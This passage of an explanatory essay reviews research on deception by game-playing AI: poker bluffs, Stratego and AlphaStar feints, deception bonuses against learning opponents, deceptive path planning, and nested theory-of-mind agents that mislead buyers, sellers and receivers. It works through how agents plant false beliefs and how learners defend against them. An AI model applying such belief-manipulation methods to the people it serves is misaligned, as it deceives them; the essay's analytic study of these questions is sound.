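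They did not test poker, where neither assumption would produce sensible bluffs. A paranoid program would predict a call every time it bluffed, so it would never bluff. An overconfident one would predict a fold half the time, regardless of what an opponent could infer from the bet, so it would bluff with every weak hand whenever it could bet less than the pot. The paranoid assumption is also harsher than the one behind equilibrium play, where an opponent may know how often the program bluffs but not whether it is bluffing now.

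A more careful approach is to decide how far to trust the model. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) builds on an existing idea called a restricted Nash response. The program plans as if, with probability p, it faces an opponent who plays as its model predicts, and otherwise faces a perfect opponent who knows its strategy. It then plays the equilibrium of this combined game. The value of p sets how far the program relies on the model, from not at all at zero to completely at one.

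In the example with 100 chips, a program using this rule against the person who folds 60 per cent of the time keeps bluffing with half its weak hands until p exceeds five-sixths. Above that, the likely gain of five chips outweighs the possible loss of 25, and it bluffs with every weak hand. The switch is abrupt because the example is so simple. In full poker, with many hands and bet sizes, a program can adapt gradually. Tic-tac-toe is more like the simple example. Milec and colleagues find that a gamble there, like the earlier one against the child, is worth taking only when p is above one-half.

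Their new method addresses mistakes that come late in a game. Earlier methods used the model only as far as the search looked ahead, and assumed perfect play after that. The new method applies the model to the rest of the game as well. The researchers tested it in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with two betting rounds. One scripted opponent only checked or folded in the first round and only bet or called in the second. When it relied entirely on the model, the new method won 2.3 units a hand against this opponent, compared with 1 for the earlier method. Against a variant that also folded to bets in the second round, it won 4.2 compared with 1. Against 1,000 randomly generated strategies, the difference was much smaller, at 2.54 compared with 2.48.

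They also tried a tiny game of Battleships against an opponent who always shot at the top-left square last. The new method hid its ship there and won every time. The earlier method did no better than equilibrium play when it looked only one of the opponent's moves ahead. Hiding the ship there exploits the opponent's habit without creating any new false belief.

All these opponents were programs, and the method started with a model of each. The experiments therefore show how much a good model helps, but not whether a program can learn one from a person quickly enough to use it.

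### Stratego

In Stratego, each player sets out 40 pieces, and the opponent learns a piece's rank only when it fights. In 2022, Google DeepMind presented DeepNash, which was trained to approach an equilibrium by playing against itself and had no model of its particular opponent.

DeepNash's makers described a game in which it chased a strong enemy piece with an unidentified Scout, one of the weakest pieces in Stratego. Normally only a very strong piece would do this. The opponent apparently mistook the Scout for the Marshal, the highest piece, and brought up the Spy, which can capture a Marshal by attacking it. The Spy attacked the Scout and was captured.

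Bringing up the Spy is clearer evidence of a false belief than a fold in poker, because the move makes little sense unless the player thinks the Marshal is there. But this is one game that DeepNash's makers chose to describe, and it doesn't show how often DeepNash's bluffs worked.

In 2025, another group of researchers presented Ataraxos, which combined self-play with search during the game. They reported that it was far stronger than the best human players. As with the poker results, a higher win rate doesn't by itself show how much a program bluffs or how often people believe its bluffs.

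### AlphaStar's reported feints

StarCraft II players see only the parts of the map near their own forces, so they too can have false beliefs about what is hidden. Park and colleagues claim in *AI Deception* that AlphaStar's game data show it had learned the feints mentioned earlier, and that these helped it defeat 99.8 per cent of active human players.

Their evidence is thin. They cite one source for the feints and describe no particular game. They don't say how often AlphaStar feinted or compare its results with and without feints. The 99.8 per cent figure measures AlphaStar's overall strength, which also depended on how well it built up its economy and controlled its units in battle.

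An army that approaches and then retreats may be abandoning a real attack rather than feinting, because AlphaStar might have changed its plan after detecting the defences. A better test would start from a saved position in which AlphaStar sends out such an army, and change only whether the opponent can see it coming. If AlphaStar stopped sending the army when the opponent couldn't see it, that would suggest that the purpose was to influence the opponent. AlphaStar plausibly learned to feint, since feints can help a player win this kind of game, but without such a test, Park and colleagues have not established that it did.

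In their survey, Park and colleagues credit Pluribus with the first superhuman performance in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Brown and Sandholm claim this for the six-player game in their paper on Pluribus, and Libratus had already beaten professionals in the two-player game in 2017. The error doesn't affect the argument about bluffing, but it suggests that the survey's summaries of individual systems aren't always reliable, which is another reason to check the claim against the original games.

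AlphaStar's tactics may also have been less robust than an equilibrium bluff. Brown and Sandholm observe that people learned with experience to beat the programs for StarCraft II and Dota 2, another video game, and suggest this may be because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium. A feint that works only until opponents recognise it is more like a trap in Go than a bluff in Kuhn poker.

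### Whether a random bluff deceives

Park and colleagues count Pluribus's bluffing as learned deception, citing a video of the hand described earlier. Carnegie Mellon University published similar footage with a caption about "a massive bluff against pro players". One hand doesn't establish a pattern, but Brown and Sandholm call bluffing necessary to any competitive poker strategy, so Pluribus must have bluffed regularly to play as well as it did.

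Brown and Sandholm describe the behaviour differently. They say Pluribus balances its actions across all its possible hands "so as to remain unpredictable to the opponent", and Libratus has to stop opponents from learning too much about its cards. On this view, the randomness withholds information from opponents, which doesn't necessarily give them a false belief. Some formal work on deception leaves out randomised strategies.

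The mathematics gives some support to the view that a poker program's bluffs are not deceptive. An opponent who knows the program's equilibrium strategy has correct probabilities for its hidden cards after every bet. When the program bluffs with a particular weak hand, checking would do just as well on average, so it is hard to say that it bet in order to create a false belief. Similarly, few people would say that a rock-paper-scissors player who throws paper at random has deceived anyone.

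But unpredictability doesn't fully explain a bluff. In rock-paper-scissors, a random choice doesn't suggest anything false. A bluff has to make a weak hand look strong, so the player must bet the same amount as with a strong hand. A program that bet at random without considering its cards would be just as unpredictable, but it would play badly. The equilibrium program bets all its strong hands and some of its weak ones, so that the weak ones can pass for strong. John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, seems to have seen no conflict between unpredictability and deception as descriptions of bluffing. In a remark that Moravčík and colleagues quote, he said that real life consists of bluffing and "little tactics of deception", and that this was what games were about in his theory.

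Much of the disagreement arises because some people judge the whole strategy and others a single hand. The equilibrium strategy as a whole conceals cards but doesn't mislead an opponent who understands it. In a single hand, a bluff raises the probability the opponent assigns to something false. In the 100-chip example, that probability rises from 50 to 67 per cent, and whether this counts as a false belief is as unclear as it was in the war game. The professionals who played Pluribus also didn't know its strategy and may have misjudged how often it bluffed. Asking them to estimate its hand before each decision would have provided some evidence, but the match reports contain no such estimates.

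The case that a program misleads its opponent is clearer when it bluffs because a model predicts that this particular person folds too often. If the person learned that the program was betting every weak hand, they would call every time, and the program would have to stop. An equilibrium program could publish its bluffing frequency and keep playing the same way.

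## Repeated play against an opponent who learns

A pool shark is a skilled player who loses a few games for small stakes, lets the opponent believe the shark is the weaker player, and then wins when the stakes go up. This works only if the opponent doesn't know the strategy, whereas a program that bluffs at equilibrium could publish its own. The opponent can see the whole table and may judge every shot correctly, but is wrong about how the shark will play next. This kind of deception is therefore possible in any game that people play more than once, including Tic-tac-toe.

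Suppose the shark loses three games at 10 dollars each and then wins one at 200. A program that scored each game separately would never lose the first three on purpose, but one that added up its winnings over the evening would if its opponent model predicted that the losses would lead to the bigger bet.

### An opponent who counts

In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues use the pool shark to introduce a mathematical model. Two players play the same game repeatedly, each choosing a move without seeing the other's. One player, the planner, knows how the other, the learner, chooses its moves. The learner calculates what each of its possible moves would have earned in total against all the planner's past moves, and picks the one with the highest total. This is the best way to play if the planner chooses every move at random with the same fixed probabilities,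 which is what the learner in effect believes.

To measure what deception adds, Ahmadi and colleagues compare it with non-deceptive play, which they define as a fixed mixture of moves that the planner announces at the start and keeps to. Announcing every move in advance would also be honest, but the planner would then always lose in a game like rock-paper-scissors. Under their definition, equilibrium bluffing is honest. The "deception bonus" is the total payoff from the best possible sequence of moves against the learner, minus the total from the best announced mixture.

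In one of their games, the planner plays a or b, and the learner guesses which or passes. The planner's payoffs are:

| Planner's move | Learner guesses a | Learner guesses b | Learner passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The learner gets the opposite amounts, except that passing earns it just enough to make it pass when a and b look equally likely. The best mixture the planner can announce is half a and half b. The learner then passes every time, and the planner's expected total is 0.

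Now suppose the planner announces nothing and alternates, starting with b:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | b | a | b | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Learner | a | b | pass | b | pass | b | pass | b | pass | b |
| Planner's payoff | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In round 1 the learner has no record of past moves, so it takes the first option on its list. By round 2 it has seen b once, so it guesses b and loses to the other move. The two moves are then level in the record, so the learner passes, and the planner plays b to put it ahead again. The planner earns 6 points in ten rounds, and continues to earn about half a point a round in longer games. No other sequence does better, because after round 1 the planner can win only by playing the move it has used less often. Each such win levels the record, and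 the planner needs another round to make it uneven again.

The planner wins the first of its six points, in round 1, because it knows how the learner breaks ties, not because the learner has a false belief about the planner's habits. The other five do depend on such a belief, since each time the learner has seen more b than a and expects b. Anyone who looked at the order of the moves would spot the pattern within a few rounds, but the learner never does because it keeps only totals.

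### Large bonuses, no bonus, and sacrifices

The bonus can be much larger. Suppose the planner also has a move c, which takes 100 points from the learner if the learner passes and does nothing otherwise. The planner plays b and then a, which evens out the learner's record of the two moves. The learner has never seen c, so passing looks safe, and the planner plays c. The learner never passes again but keeps guessing wrongly, and the planner finishes ten rounds with 109 points. Announcing a mixture would earn almost nothing, because the learner would pass only if the announced chance of c were tiny.

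Other games offer no bonus. If one of the learner's options is best whatever the planner does, the learner always takes it, regardless of past moves.

A third case resembles the pool shark but turns out differently. Ahmadi and colleagues use it to show that a planner has to look ahead. The learner's better choice is left if it expects the planner to play b, and right if it expects a. The planner gets nothing for playing a. For playing b, it gets 1 if the learner goes left and, say, 10 if the learner goes right. A planner that takes the best payoff available in each round always plays b, so the learner always goes left and the planner earns 10 over ten rounds. If the planner alternates a and b, it earns nothing in five rounds and 10 in each of the other five, for a total of 50.

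However, the planner could earn nearly the same openly. If it announced that it would play *a* slightly more than half the time, the learner would go right every time and the planner would average just under 50, so the bonus is close to zero. A player who gives something up early may therefore be deceiving nobody. A better test of deception is whether the plan would still work if the other player knew about it.

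### Finding the best sequence

With three moves and 25 rounds, the planner can play more than 800 billion sequences. But the learner's choice depends only on how often the planner has made each move, which leaves 3,276 possible sets of counts. The planner can work through these in order, storing the best total score that leads to each one. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that this finds the best sequence against any learner that relies only on these counts. The computation grows quickly with the number of moves, so the method suits small games.

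If the learner remembers only the last m rounds and no payoff is negative, a shortcut guarantees the planner at least half the best possible total. The planner divides the game into blocks of m rounds. In one block it ignores its own payoff and fills the learner's memory with whatever moves will let it profit most in the next block. It then takes that profit and repeats the cycle, so the first block serves roughly to mislead the learner about how the planner will play in the second.

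If the planner doesn't know exactly how the learner learns but has a list of possible rules, it can try the sequence of moves designed for each rule and return more often to those that score well. This also secures about half the best total in a long game. The method requires a neutral move that scores zero for both players, which the planner can repeat until the learner's memory is blank.

For large games with unlimited memory, an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that even getting within a constant factor of the best total is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. The planner's moves set each variable to true or false, and the learner makes one very damaging mistake only if those settings solve the puzzle. The result holds even when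 one player's gain is the other's loss.

The proof concerns games built to be hard, with one very large payoff, and the researchers leave open whether the result holds when payoffs are small whole numbers. A deception can also take a long time to prepare. In another game they constructed, the planner has only five moves but needs 12,901 rounds to cause a single mistake.

### The bonus in random games

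Ahmadi and colleagues estimated how large the bonus usually is by drawing payoffs at random between −1 and 1 and averaging the bonus over 500 games for each setting. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the bonus was substantial, grew with the number of moves, and rose roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. It stayed low when they drew the two players' payoffs independently. They suggest that deception tends to help in competitive settings and adds little when both players could benefit from the same outcome.

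That explanation is plausible, but the measurements also reflect how predictable this learner is. The planner can predict the learner's next move exactly and choose the best reply, as it did in round 1 of the guessing game, while an announced mixture does not use that prediction. The researchers think this predictability may be why the bonus grows with the number of moves. The experiments do not measure separately how much the planner gains by predicting the learner and how much it gains by misleading it.

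### Whether a deception can last

The forum post about Alice and Bob conjectures that lasting deception needs a running model of the target, because two alternatives have weaknesses. One is a simple trick, such as acting confident with bad cards. If Bob uses it, Alice will see the cards at the end of some hands and soon make the connection. The post's writer used such tricks in childhood games against brothers. Each trick usually worked once or twice and failed by the third attempt, and the writer then lost for several rounds while thinking of a new one.

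Bob could instead rely on a complicated habit, such as a practised feel for when Alice will fold. Alice may never work out what he is doing, but she can notice that she is losing and change how she makes decisions. Bob developed his habit against her old way of playing, and he can rebuild it only by playing more.

A running model avoids both problems, according to the post. Bob gives the model whatever evidence Alice receives and watches how its predictions change. He can then tell roughly when she will start to read confidence as a sign of weakness, and from then on he acts confident when he has good cards.

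The guessing game is a counterexample to the first step. Alternating b and a is a very simple trick, yet it works against the counting learner forever. A trick stops working only if the target can notice it. The post largely assumes that the target can, because it defines a simple trick as one that Alice can learn. Its argument about complicated habits similarly depends on Alice changing her method when she loses, which the counting learner never does.

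*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the post's claim against a more capable learner. An agent crosses a grid towards one of five possible goals, and a neural network predicts the goal from roughly the first half of the route. After each of 400 trips, the network trains on the whole route and the true goal, and the agent receives the network's prediction.

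Two existing methods, which plan ambiguous routes without adapting to the observer, lost their effect as the observer learned, though one had deceived it fairly well at first. An agent that adjusted its routes after every trip also became less effective, because each adjustment responded to an observer that had since improved. The researchers' own method adds a second adjustment every two trips, meant to find a starting strategy that will still work after the observer's next updates. Throughout the 400 trips, the observer gave the true goal a lower probability against this method than against any other, though its routes were slightly longer.

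In a harder version, a pirate chased the agent by heading for whichever goal the observer thought most likely. With every method, the agent was caught more often as the observer gained experience, but the new method's results worsened most slowly.

The experiment supports the idea that a deceiver has to keep ahead of a learning target, but it is weaker evidence that the deceiver needs a running model of that target. The new method adjusts its own strategy and does not simulate the observer the way Bob simulates Alice. Its calculations during the experiment also left out some terms for speed, so it isn't clear how much of its success came from anticipating the observer and how much from varying its routes. Cao and colleagues rewarded the agent directly for hiding its goal, so the results do not show that deception emerges from an ordinary reward.

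### Acting erratically or ignoring signals

According to the post, one of Alice's two defences is to play erratically, so that small errors in Bob's model lead to badly wrong predictions. This would probably hurt her results only slightly if she plays fairly well, but Bob can still keep up if she isn't erratic enough. In the guessing game, the defence works perfectly and sacrifices almost nothing, because a learner that guesses a or b by tossing a coin breaks even on average, whatever the planner does. Where one option is clearly best, as in the game with no bonus, random play would only lose points.

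Alice could also stop paying attention to Bob's signals. The post argues that this would hurt Bob equally whichever method he used, so it doesn't count against modelling. That is a fair reason to prefer modelling to the other two methods, but it doesn't show that modelling keeps working. A learner in the guessing game that ignored the record and always passed would lose nothing, and a planner with a perfect model of it would earn 0. The post adds that Bob can use his model to predict which actions would make Alice stop listening. This helps only if he has some less suspicious action that still misleads her.

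### Learning rules that deny a lasting bonus

A learner can use the past and still protect itself. A common way to judge a learning rule is by its regret, which here means the gap between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by playing its best single option in every round. In the ten rounds above, the counting learner lost 6 and passing every time would have lost nothing, so its regret was 6, which is also what the planner won. A no-regret rule guarantees that average regret per round shrinks towards zero against any opponent. One example is Multiplicative Weights, which chooses at random but strongly favours options with high total past payoffs.

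Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that such a rule is enough to protect the learner when one side's gain is the other's loss. The learner gets at least what minimax play would guarantee, minus its regret, so the planner can gain at most the ordinary value of the game plus that regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) adds that a planner has to exploit the particular way the learner updates to collect the regret as well as the value. The large bonuses in Ahmadi and colleagues' random competitive games therefore depend on a naive opponent, and a no-regret learner would reduce them to almost nothing per round.

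A no-regret rule is also enough in any game where the learner has only two options. With three options, and interests that are not directly opposed, it may fail. Deng and colleagues give an example, shown here with the planner's payoff first and a small figure of 0.01 filled in:

| Planner's move | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
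| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The best announced mixture earns the planner 0. Suppose instead that the planner plays top for 50 rounds and then bottom for 50 against the counting learner. In the first half, the learner plays left, the planner earns nothing, and the total for middle falls to −50. After one round of bottom, the total for left drops below 0. Middle is now the learner's best reply, but its total is still negative, so the learner plays right, whose total is 0. The planner earns 2 in each of the remaining 49 rounds, or 98 altogether.

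The learner's regret, the ordinary measure of its performance, is only 0.5, because it loses half a point and no single option would have earned it more than 0. Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan earns about one point per round against a class of rules that favour whichever option has done best so far, including Multiplicative Weights.

The mistake shows up under a stricter measure, swap regret, which is how much the learner would have gained by replacing each of its options with another in every round it used that option. Playing middle in the 49 rounds when it played right would have earned it 49 points. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) points out that swap regret depends only on how often each pair of moves occurred together, not on their order. Even the learner in the guessing game could have protected itself by counting pairs, because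 the planner had played a every time the learner guessed b.

A no-swap-regret rule is one whose average swap regret shrinks towards zero. Deng and colleagues prove that a planner gets no lasting bonus against a learner that uses one. Across all the rounds in which the learner chose a particular option, the planner's moves form some mixture. If the learner has almost no swap regret, its option was close to the best reply to that mixture, so the planner earned about what it would have earned by announcing the mixture. That cannot be more than the best announced mixture would earn. The same holds for every other option, and therefore for the whole game.

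Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove a converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. If a learning rule can be made to incur a swap regret of R, there is some game in which a planner can earn R/2 more than the best announced strategy would. The game is constructed for the proof, so the result does not mean that such a learner is exploitable in every game.

These theorems count against the post's conclusion. Bob may not need a running model, as the counting learner showed, and even a perfect model may not be enough against a no-swap-regret learner. If Alice and Bob are the only players, poker is a game of opposed interests, so an ordinary no-regret rule would protect Alice in the long run. She could still lose chips in particular hands because of false beliefs, but her average loss from Bob's changes of strategy would shrink towards zero.

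A long-run guarantee may take many rounds to offer much protection. The usual guarantees let total swap regret grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average per round falls only tenfold when the game becomes a hundred times longer. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also says that the planner's advantage can fade very slowly. Such guarantees therefore do little to constrain a planner that plays each opponent only briefly.

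Private information makes a learner harder to protect when the players' interests are not directly opposed. Mansour and colleagues consider a learner with a private type, such as how much a buyer values an item. They describe a game where a planner earns a lasting bonus even if the learner runs a separate no-swap-regret rule for each type. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) defines a broader measure, "profile swap regret", for a class of games that includes these. It proves that a learner is impossible to exploit in this way if and only if it keeps this measure low, and that efficient rules can do so.

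The plans above all assume that the planner knows what the learner wants, but it may not. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a planner that knows only that the learner has one of two possible sets of payoffs. Whatever method the planner uses, some no-regret learner can make it earn less than the best announced strategy would in one of the two cases, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Such a planner may not earn even what honest play would have brought it with full knowledge, let alone a bonus.

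## When the opponent models the agent in return

The learners in the guessing game could protect themselves by keeping better records, without asking why the planner made its moves, but people often do ask why. A seller who watches a buyer walk away may conclude that the buyer doesn't want the item, or that the buyer wants a lower price. If buyers expect sellers to draw the second conclusion, they have less reason to walk away. The planning loop described earlier predicts what the other player will believe after a move, but doesn't account for the possibility that the other player suspects this kind of planning.

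### Theory-of-mind levels

A player's theory-of-mind level is the number of layers of "I think that you think" in its model of the other player. Papers number the levels differently, and the main studies here start at −1. A level −1 player has no model of the other player and only reacts. A level 0 player models the other as level −1, so it can infer from the other player's moves what that player wants or holds, but not that the other player has beliefs about it. A level 1 player models the other as level 0, so it can predict how its own moves will change the other's beliefs. A level 2 player can also recognise that the other may be choosing moves to influence its beliefs.

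In the opening poker hand, the person who took the bet as a sign of strength was reasoning at level 0, and the program with the belief model was at level 1.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the levels interact. Suppose both players are known to favour rock:

| Level | Expects the other to play | Plays |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | No prediction | Rock |
| 0 | Rock | Paper |
| 1 | Paper | Scissors |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock |
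| 3 | Rock | Paper |

Each level beats the one directly below it, but a higher level isn't always better. Level 2 loses to level 0, level 1 loses to someone who plays rock out of habit, and level 3 makes the same move as level 0.

### Planning with beliefs about beliefs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, turned nested reasoning into a general planning method, the interactive POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of planning when the planner can't see the whole situation. In a common example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The player earns 10 points for opening the prize door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 each time they listen for a growl. The growl seems to come from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. After one growl,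 opening the other door would lose 6.5 points on average, so the player should listen again. After two growls from the same side, the player is 97 per cent sure where the tiger is and should open the other door.

The interactive version adds a second player with the same choices. Whenever either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. If the second player opened a door between the two growls, the first growl no longer helps locate the tiger. A creak signals that the second player opened a door, but the first player can mishear it. The first player therefore also has to consider how likely the second player was to open a door, which depends on the growls the second player has heard.

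A planner of this kind assigns probabilities to combinations of the tiger's position and a model of the other player, including that player's beliefs. After each turn, it works out what each version of the other player would probably have done and compares this with what it heard. It also updates the beliefs it attributes to each version. It then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that players cannot change each other's beliefs directly, only through what the other player observes. A planner that would gain if the other player held a false belief therefore has to create that belief with a move the other player will misread.

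Beliefs about beliefs could go on forever, and no computer could process them all, so in practice the planner stops at a chosen level. The work still grows quickly with each added level. With ten possible models at each of three levels, the planner has to solve about 1,000 ordinary planning problems.

### Why a shallower player cannot model a deeper one

A level 1 player models its opponent as level 0. To model a level 2 opponent correctly, it would need to include the opponent's model of it as a level 1 player. Its model of the opponent would then have to contain a complete copy of itself, including that same model. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this self-reference to the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this for every program.

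Rock-paper-scissors gives a simpler version of the problem. If two players could each predict the other's move correctly and play the best reply, both would win the same round, which is impossible.

Players at lower levels are not always manipulated by players at higher ones, although Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) conclude in *ℵ-IPOMDP* that they are "doomed to be manipulated". A minimax player of Tic-tac-toe has no model of its opponent's mind and still cannot lose, and an equilibrium poker player cannot lose on average against one opponent at any level. Players are at risk when they act on their model of the opponent and the possibilities they consider do not include the truth. Such a player may still notice that its predictions keep failing, and the same paper builds a defence on this.

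### The buyer and the seller

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, tested whether agents that only maximise reward would start to mislead each other once they had such models. A simulated buyer and seller deal with each other once, in three stages:

1. An apple and an orange lie at opposite ends of a corridor. The buyer walks to one of them and consumes it, gaining its value to the buyer minus the distance walked.
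2. The seller, who saw the choice and knows both distances but not the buyer's values, sets a price for each fruit.
3. The buyer has to buy one fruit and gains its value minus its price. The seller gains the price.

The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The buyer's total payoff is the sum of its gains in stages one and three. Every buyer has this objective, and the levels differ only in how the players predict and plan.

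The level −1 buyer treats the two stages separately. In the first, it tends to take the apple if the apple's value is greater than its distance. The level 0 seller knows this, so if the buyer walks eight steps for the apple, the seller infers that the apple is worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges just under 8 for it.

The level 1 buyer predicts this inference and plans around it. When the fruit it doesn't want is very close, it takes that fruit to make the other one cheaper later. Suppose the apple is one step away and worth 0.5 to the buyer, while the orange is nine steps away and worth 9.5. The simulated buyers sometimes chose the worse option at random, but the arithmetic is simpler without that noise:

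| | Level −1 buyer takes the orange | Level 1 buyer takes the apple |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain in stage one | 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| What the level 0 seller infers | The orange is worth at least 9 | The apple is worth at least 1 |
| Price of the orange | About 9 | About 5 |
| Buyer's gain from buying the orange | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Buyer's total | 1 | 4 |
| Seller's total | 9 | 5 |

The price of 5 comes from the seller's pricing rule, which multiplies the apple's price by the chance that the apple will sell. If the apple's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10, this product is highest at 5, which leaves 5 for the orange. The level 1 buyer gives up one point in the first stage and gains four in the third.

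The buyer also misleads the seller in less extreme cases. When the apple is seven steps away, a level −1 buyer starts to favour it at a value of 7, but a level 1 buyer does so only at about 7.5. A level 1 buyer who values the apple at 7.2 will therefore usually take the orange first, and the seller then underprices the apple.

The level 2 seller expects these tricks. When the apple is one step away, a level 1 buyer would take it regardless of preference, so the seller ignores that choice. If the buyer goes to the more distant fruit, the seller treats this as stronger evidence of preference than a level 0 seller would. If the buyer walks seven steps to the apple, the seller can infer that the apple is worth at least about 7.5 to the buyer and charge accordingly.

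A sceptical seller doesn't always recover the money. In the case in the table, a level 2 seller who learns nothing from the buyer's choice should also price both fruits at about 5. The buyer still gets the orange cheaply, but its choice now conceals its preference without misleading the seller, much like an equilibrium bluff against an opponent who knows how often the program bluffs.

The level 3 buyer tries to get around the seller's scepticism but has little opportunity to do so. It mostly acts like the level 1 buyer, with small deceptions when the fruits are about equally far away. In his lecture slides *Mind Games*, Dayan calls this buyer the "cornered hacker".

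### Measuring deception and scepticism

The researchers measured how far the seller's beliefs moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(v) is the probability the seller gave to a value v before seeing the choice, and p(v | choice) is the probability afterwards, then:

divergence = the sum, over all values v, of p(v | choice) × log₂[p(v | choice) ÷ p(v)]

The result is in bits, and zero means the seller ignored the choice. In the version without noise, a level 0 seller who sees the buyer walk eight steps for the apple narrows its possible value from 0–10 to 8–10. The remaining range is a fifth as wide, so the divergence is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If the apple was only one step away, the range shrinks by a tenth and the divergence is about 0.15 bits.

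The other measure, mutual information, is how much the choice reveals about the buyer's preference to an observer who knows how the buyer actually behaves. It is that observer's divergence, averaged over the buyer's possible choices. When the apple is one step away, a level −1 buyer reveals about 0.47 bits on average, because it takes the orange only when it strongly prefers oranges, which is one case in ten. A level 1 buyer takes the apple every time, so its choice reveals nothing.

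Together, the two measures can distinguish misleading someone from only hiding something. The level 1 buyer's choice of the nearby apple carries no information, but it moves the level 0 seller's belief by 0.15 bits, while the level 2 seller's belief doesn't move. Alon and colleagues found the same pattern in the noisy simulations. Level 1 buyers revealed much less than level −1 buyers, especially when one fruit was close, and level 2 sellers changed their beliefs less than level 0 sellers when the buyer took the nearer fruit.

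The agents' rewards did not depend on these measures, so the study directly supports the claim that reward and a model of the opponent's beliefs can be enough to produce misleading moves. It doesn't show that the belief model was necessary, because the level −1 buyer lacks foresight as well as a model of the seller. As in poker, a table of past responses could have led to the same move. The researchers attribute the deception to theory of mind combined with conflicting interests.

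### The cost of modelling too deeply

Someone who models others too deeply may conclude that a friend who didn't wave back was ignoring them on purpose, when the friend may simply not have seen them. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, simulated this kind of mistake in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. They split it as offered if the receiver accepts; otherwise, both get nothing.

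The simplest senders are at level −1. One kind makes random offers. The other starts at about zero, raises its offer after a refusal, up to a fixed limit, and otherwise keeps it low. A level 0 receiver can usually tell from the first offer which kind it faces. It accepts any worthwhile offer from a random sender, since refusing won't change the next one, and refuses low offers from the other kind until they improve.

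A level 1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which the responsive sender would hardly ever make, and then drops to very low offers. The receiver's calculation doesn't detect the change, because a random sender is as likely to produce a long run of low offers as any other particular sequence. A person might notice that the offers no longer look random, but the receiver's list of possible senders doesn't include one that pretends to be random. In a similar simulation, Alon, Barnby and colleagues found that the sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected.

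A level 2 receiver recognises the pretence. It refuses low offers and acts as though its minimum were higher than it is, which persuades some level 1 senders to offer more. The level 2 receiver therefore does better against the opponent it expects, partly by misleading the sender in return.

The same receiver does worse against level −1 senders. It takes an average of five rounds to accept that a random sender is random, compared with two for the level 0 receiver, because it suspects a trick. It makes a more serious mistake with the responsive sender. That sender's opening offer of about zero doesn't look like a level 1 sender's, so the level 2 receiver decides that the sender is random and accepts most of its low offers. The sender then has no reason to raise them, and the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct its belief.

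The loss can be large. Suppose refusing for six rounds would raise the offer to 0.5. A receiver who refused would earn 3 units over the remaining six rounds, while one who accepted 0.1 in all twelve rounds would earn 1.2.

The researchers connect these results to paranoia. The delay with the random sender does come from suspecting a plan where there is none, but the larger loss comes from concluding that the sender cannot be influenced, which is closer to helplessness than to suspicion. When the researchers made the senders' choices much more erratic, the level 2 receiver attributed random offers to a careless level 1 sender instead of a deceptive one.

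Both mistakes depend on each player assuming that the other is exactly one level below it. A player could instead spread its belief over several levels, though this would take more computation. *How much does it help to know* describes agents that do something similar, comparing the predictions from several levels with what the opponent does. Such an agent should be able to recognise a simple opponent once it has seen enough moves.

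### Whether deception drives an arms race

If the player who thinks one step further usually wins, competition might push everyone towards deeper reasoning. In *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, Sarkadi (2023) simulated societies where deceivers and investigators had different theory-of-mind levels and their strategies spread or died out under evolutionary pressure. Investigators had to be one level higher than deceivers to dominate them, which led to a cycle that Sarkadi calls an arms race. Population size and learning from others also affected how far each strategy spread.

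Alon (2026), in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, writes that his results show "a different pattern" because deep reasoning can harm the player who uses it, but the two findings are more compatible than this suggests. In the ultimatum game, the level 2 receiver did better than the level 0 receiver against a level 1 sender, which is the same one-step advantage, but did worse against simple senders. Which receiver would spread therefore depends on how common each kind of sender is, and the ultimatum study did not test this with a changing population.

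Several other results suggest that the race would slow down or stop. In the buyer and seller game, going from level −1 to level 1 gave the buyer large opportunities to deceive, but going on to level 3 added almost nothing. *Theory of mind: Did evolution fool us?* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) found that limited depth can be the best outcome of evolution even if deeper reasoning has no biological disadvantage, partly because very deep reasoners cannot fully exploit shallow ones and partly because cooperation favours lower levels.

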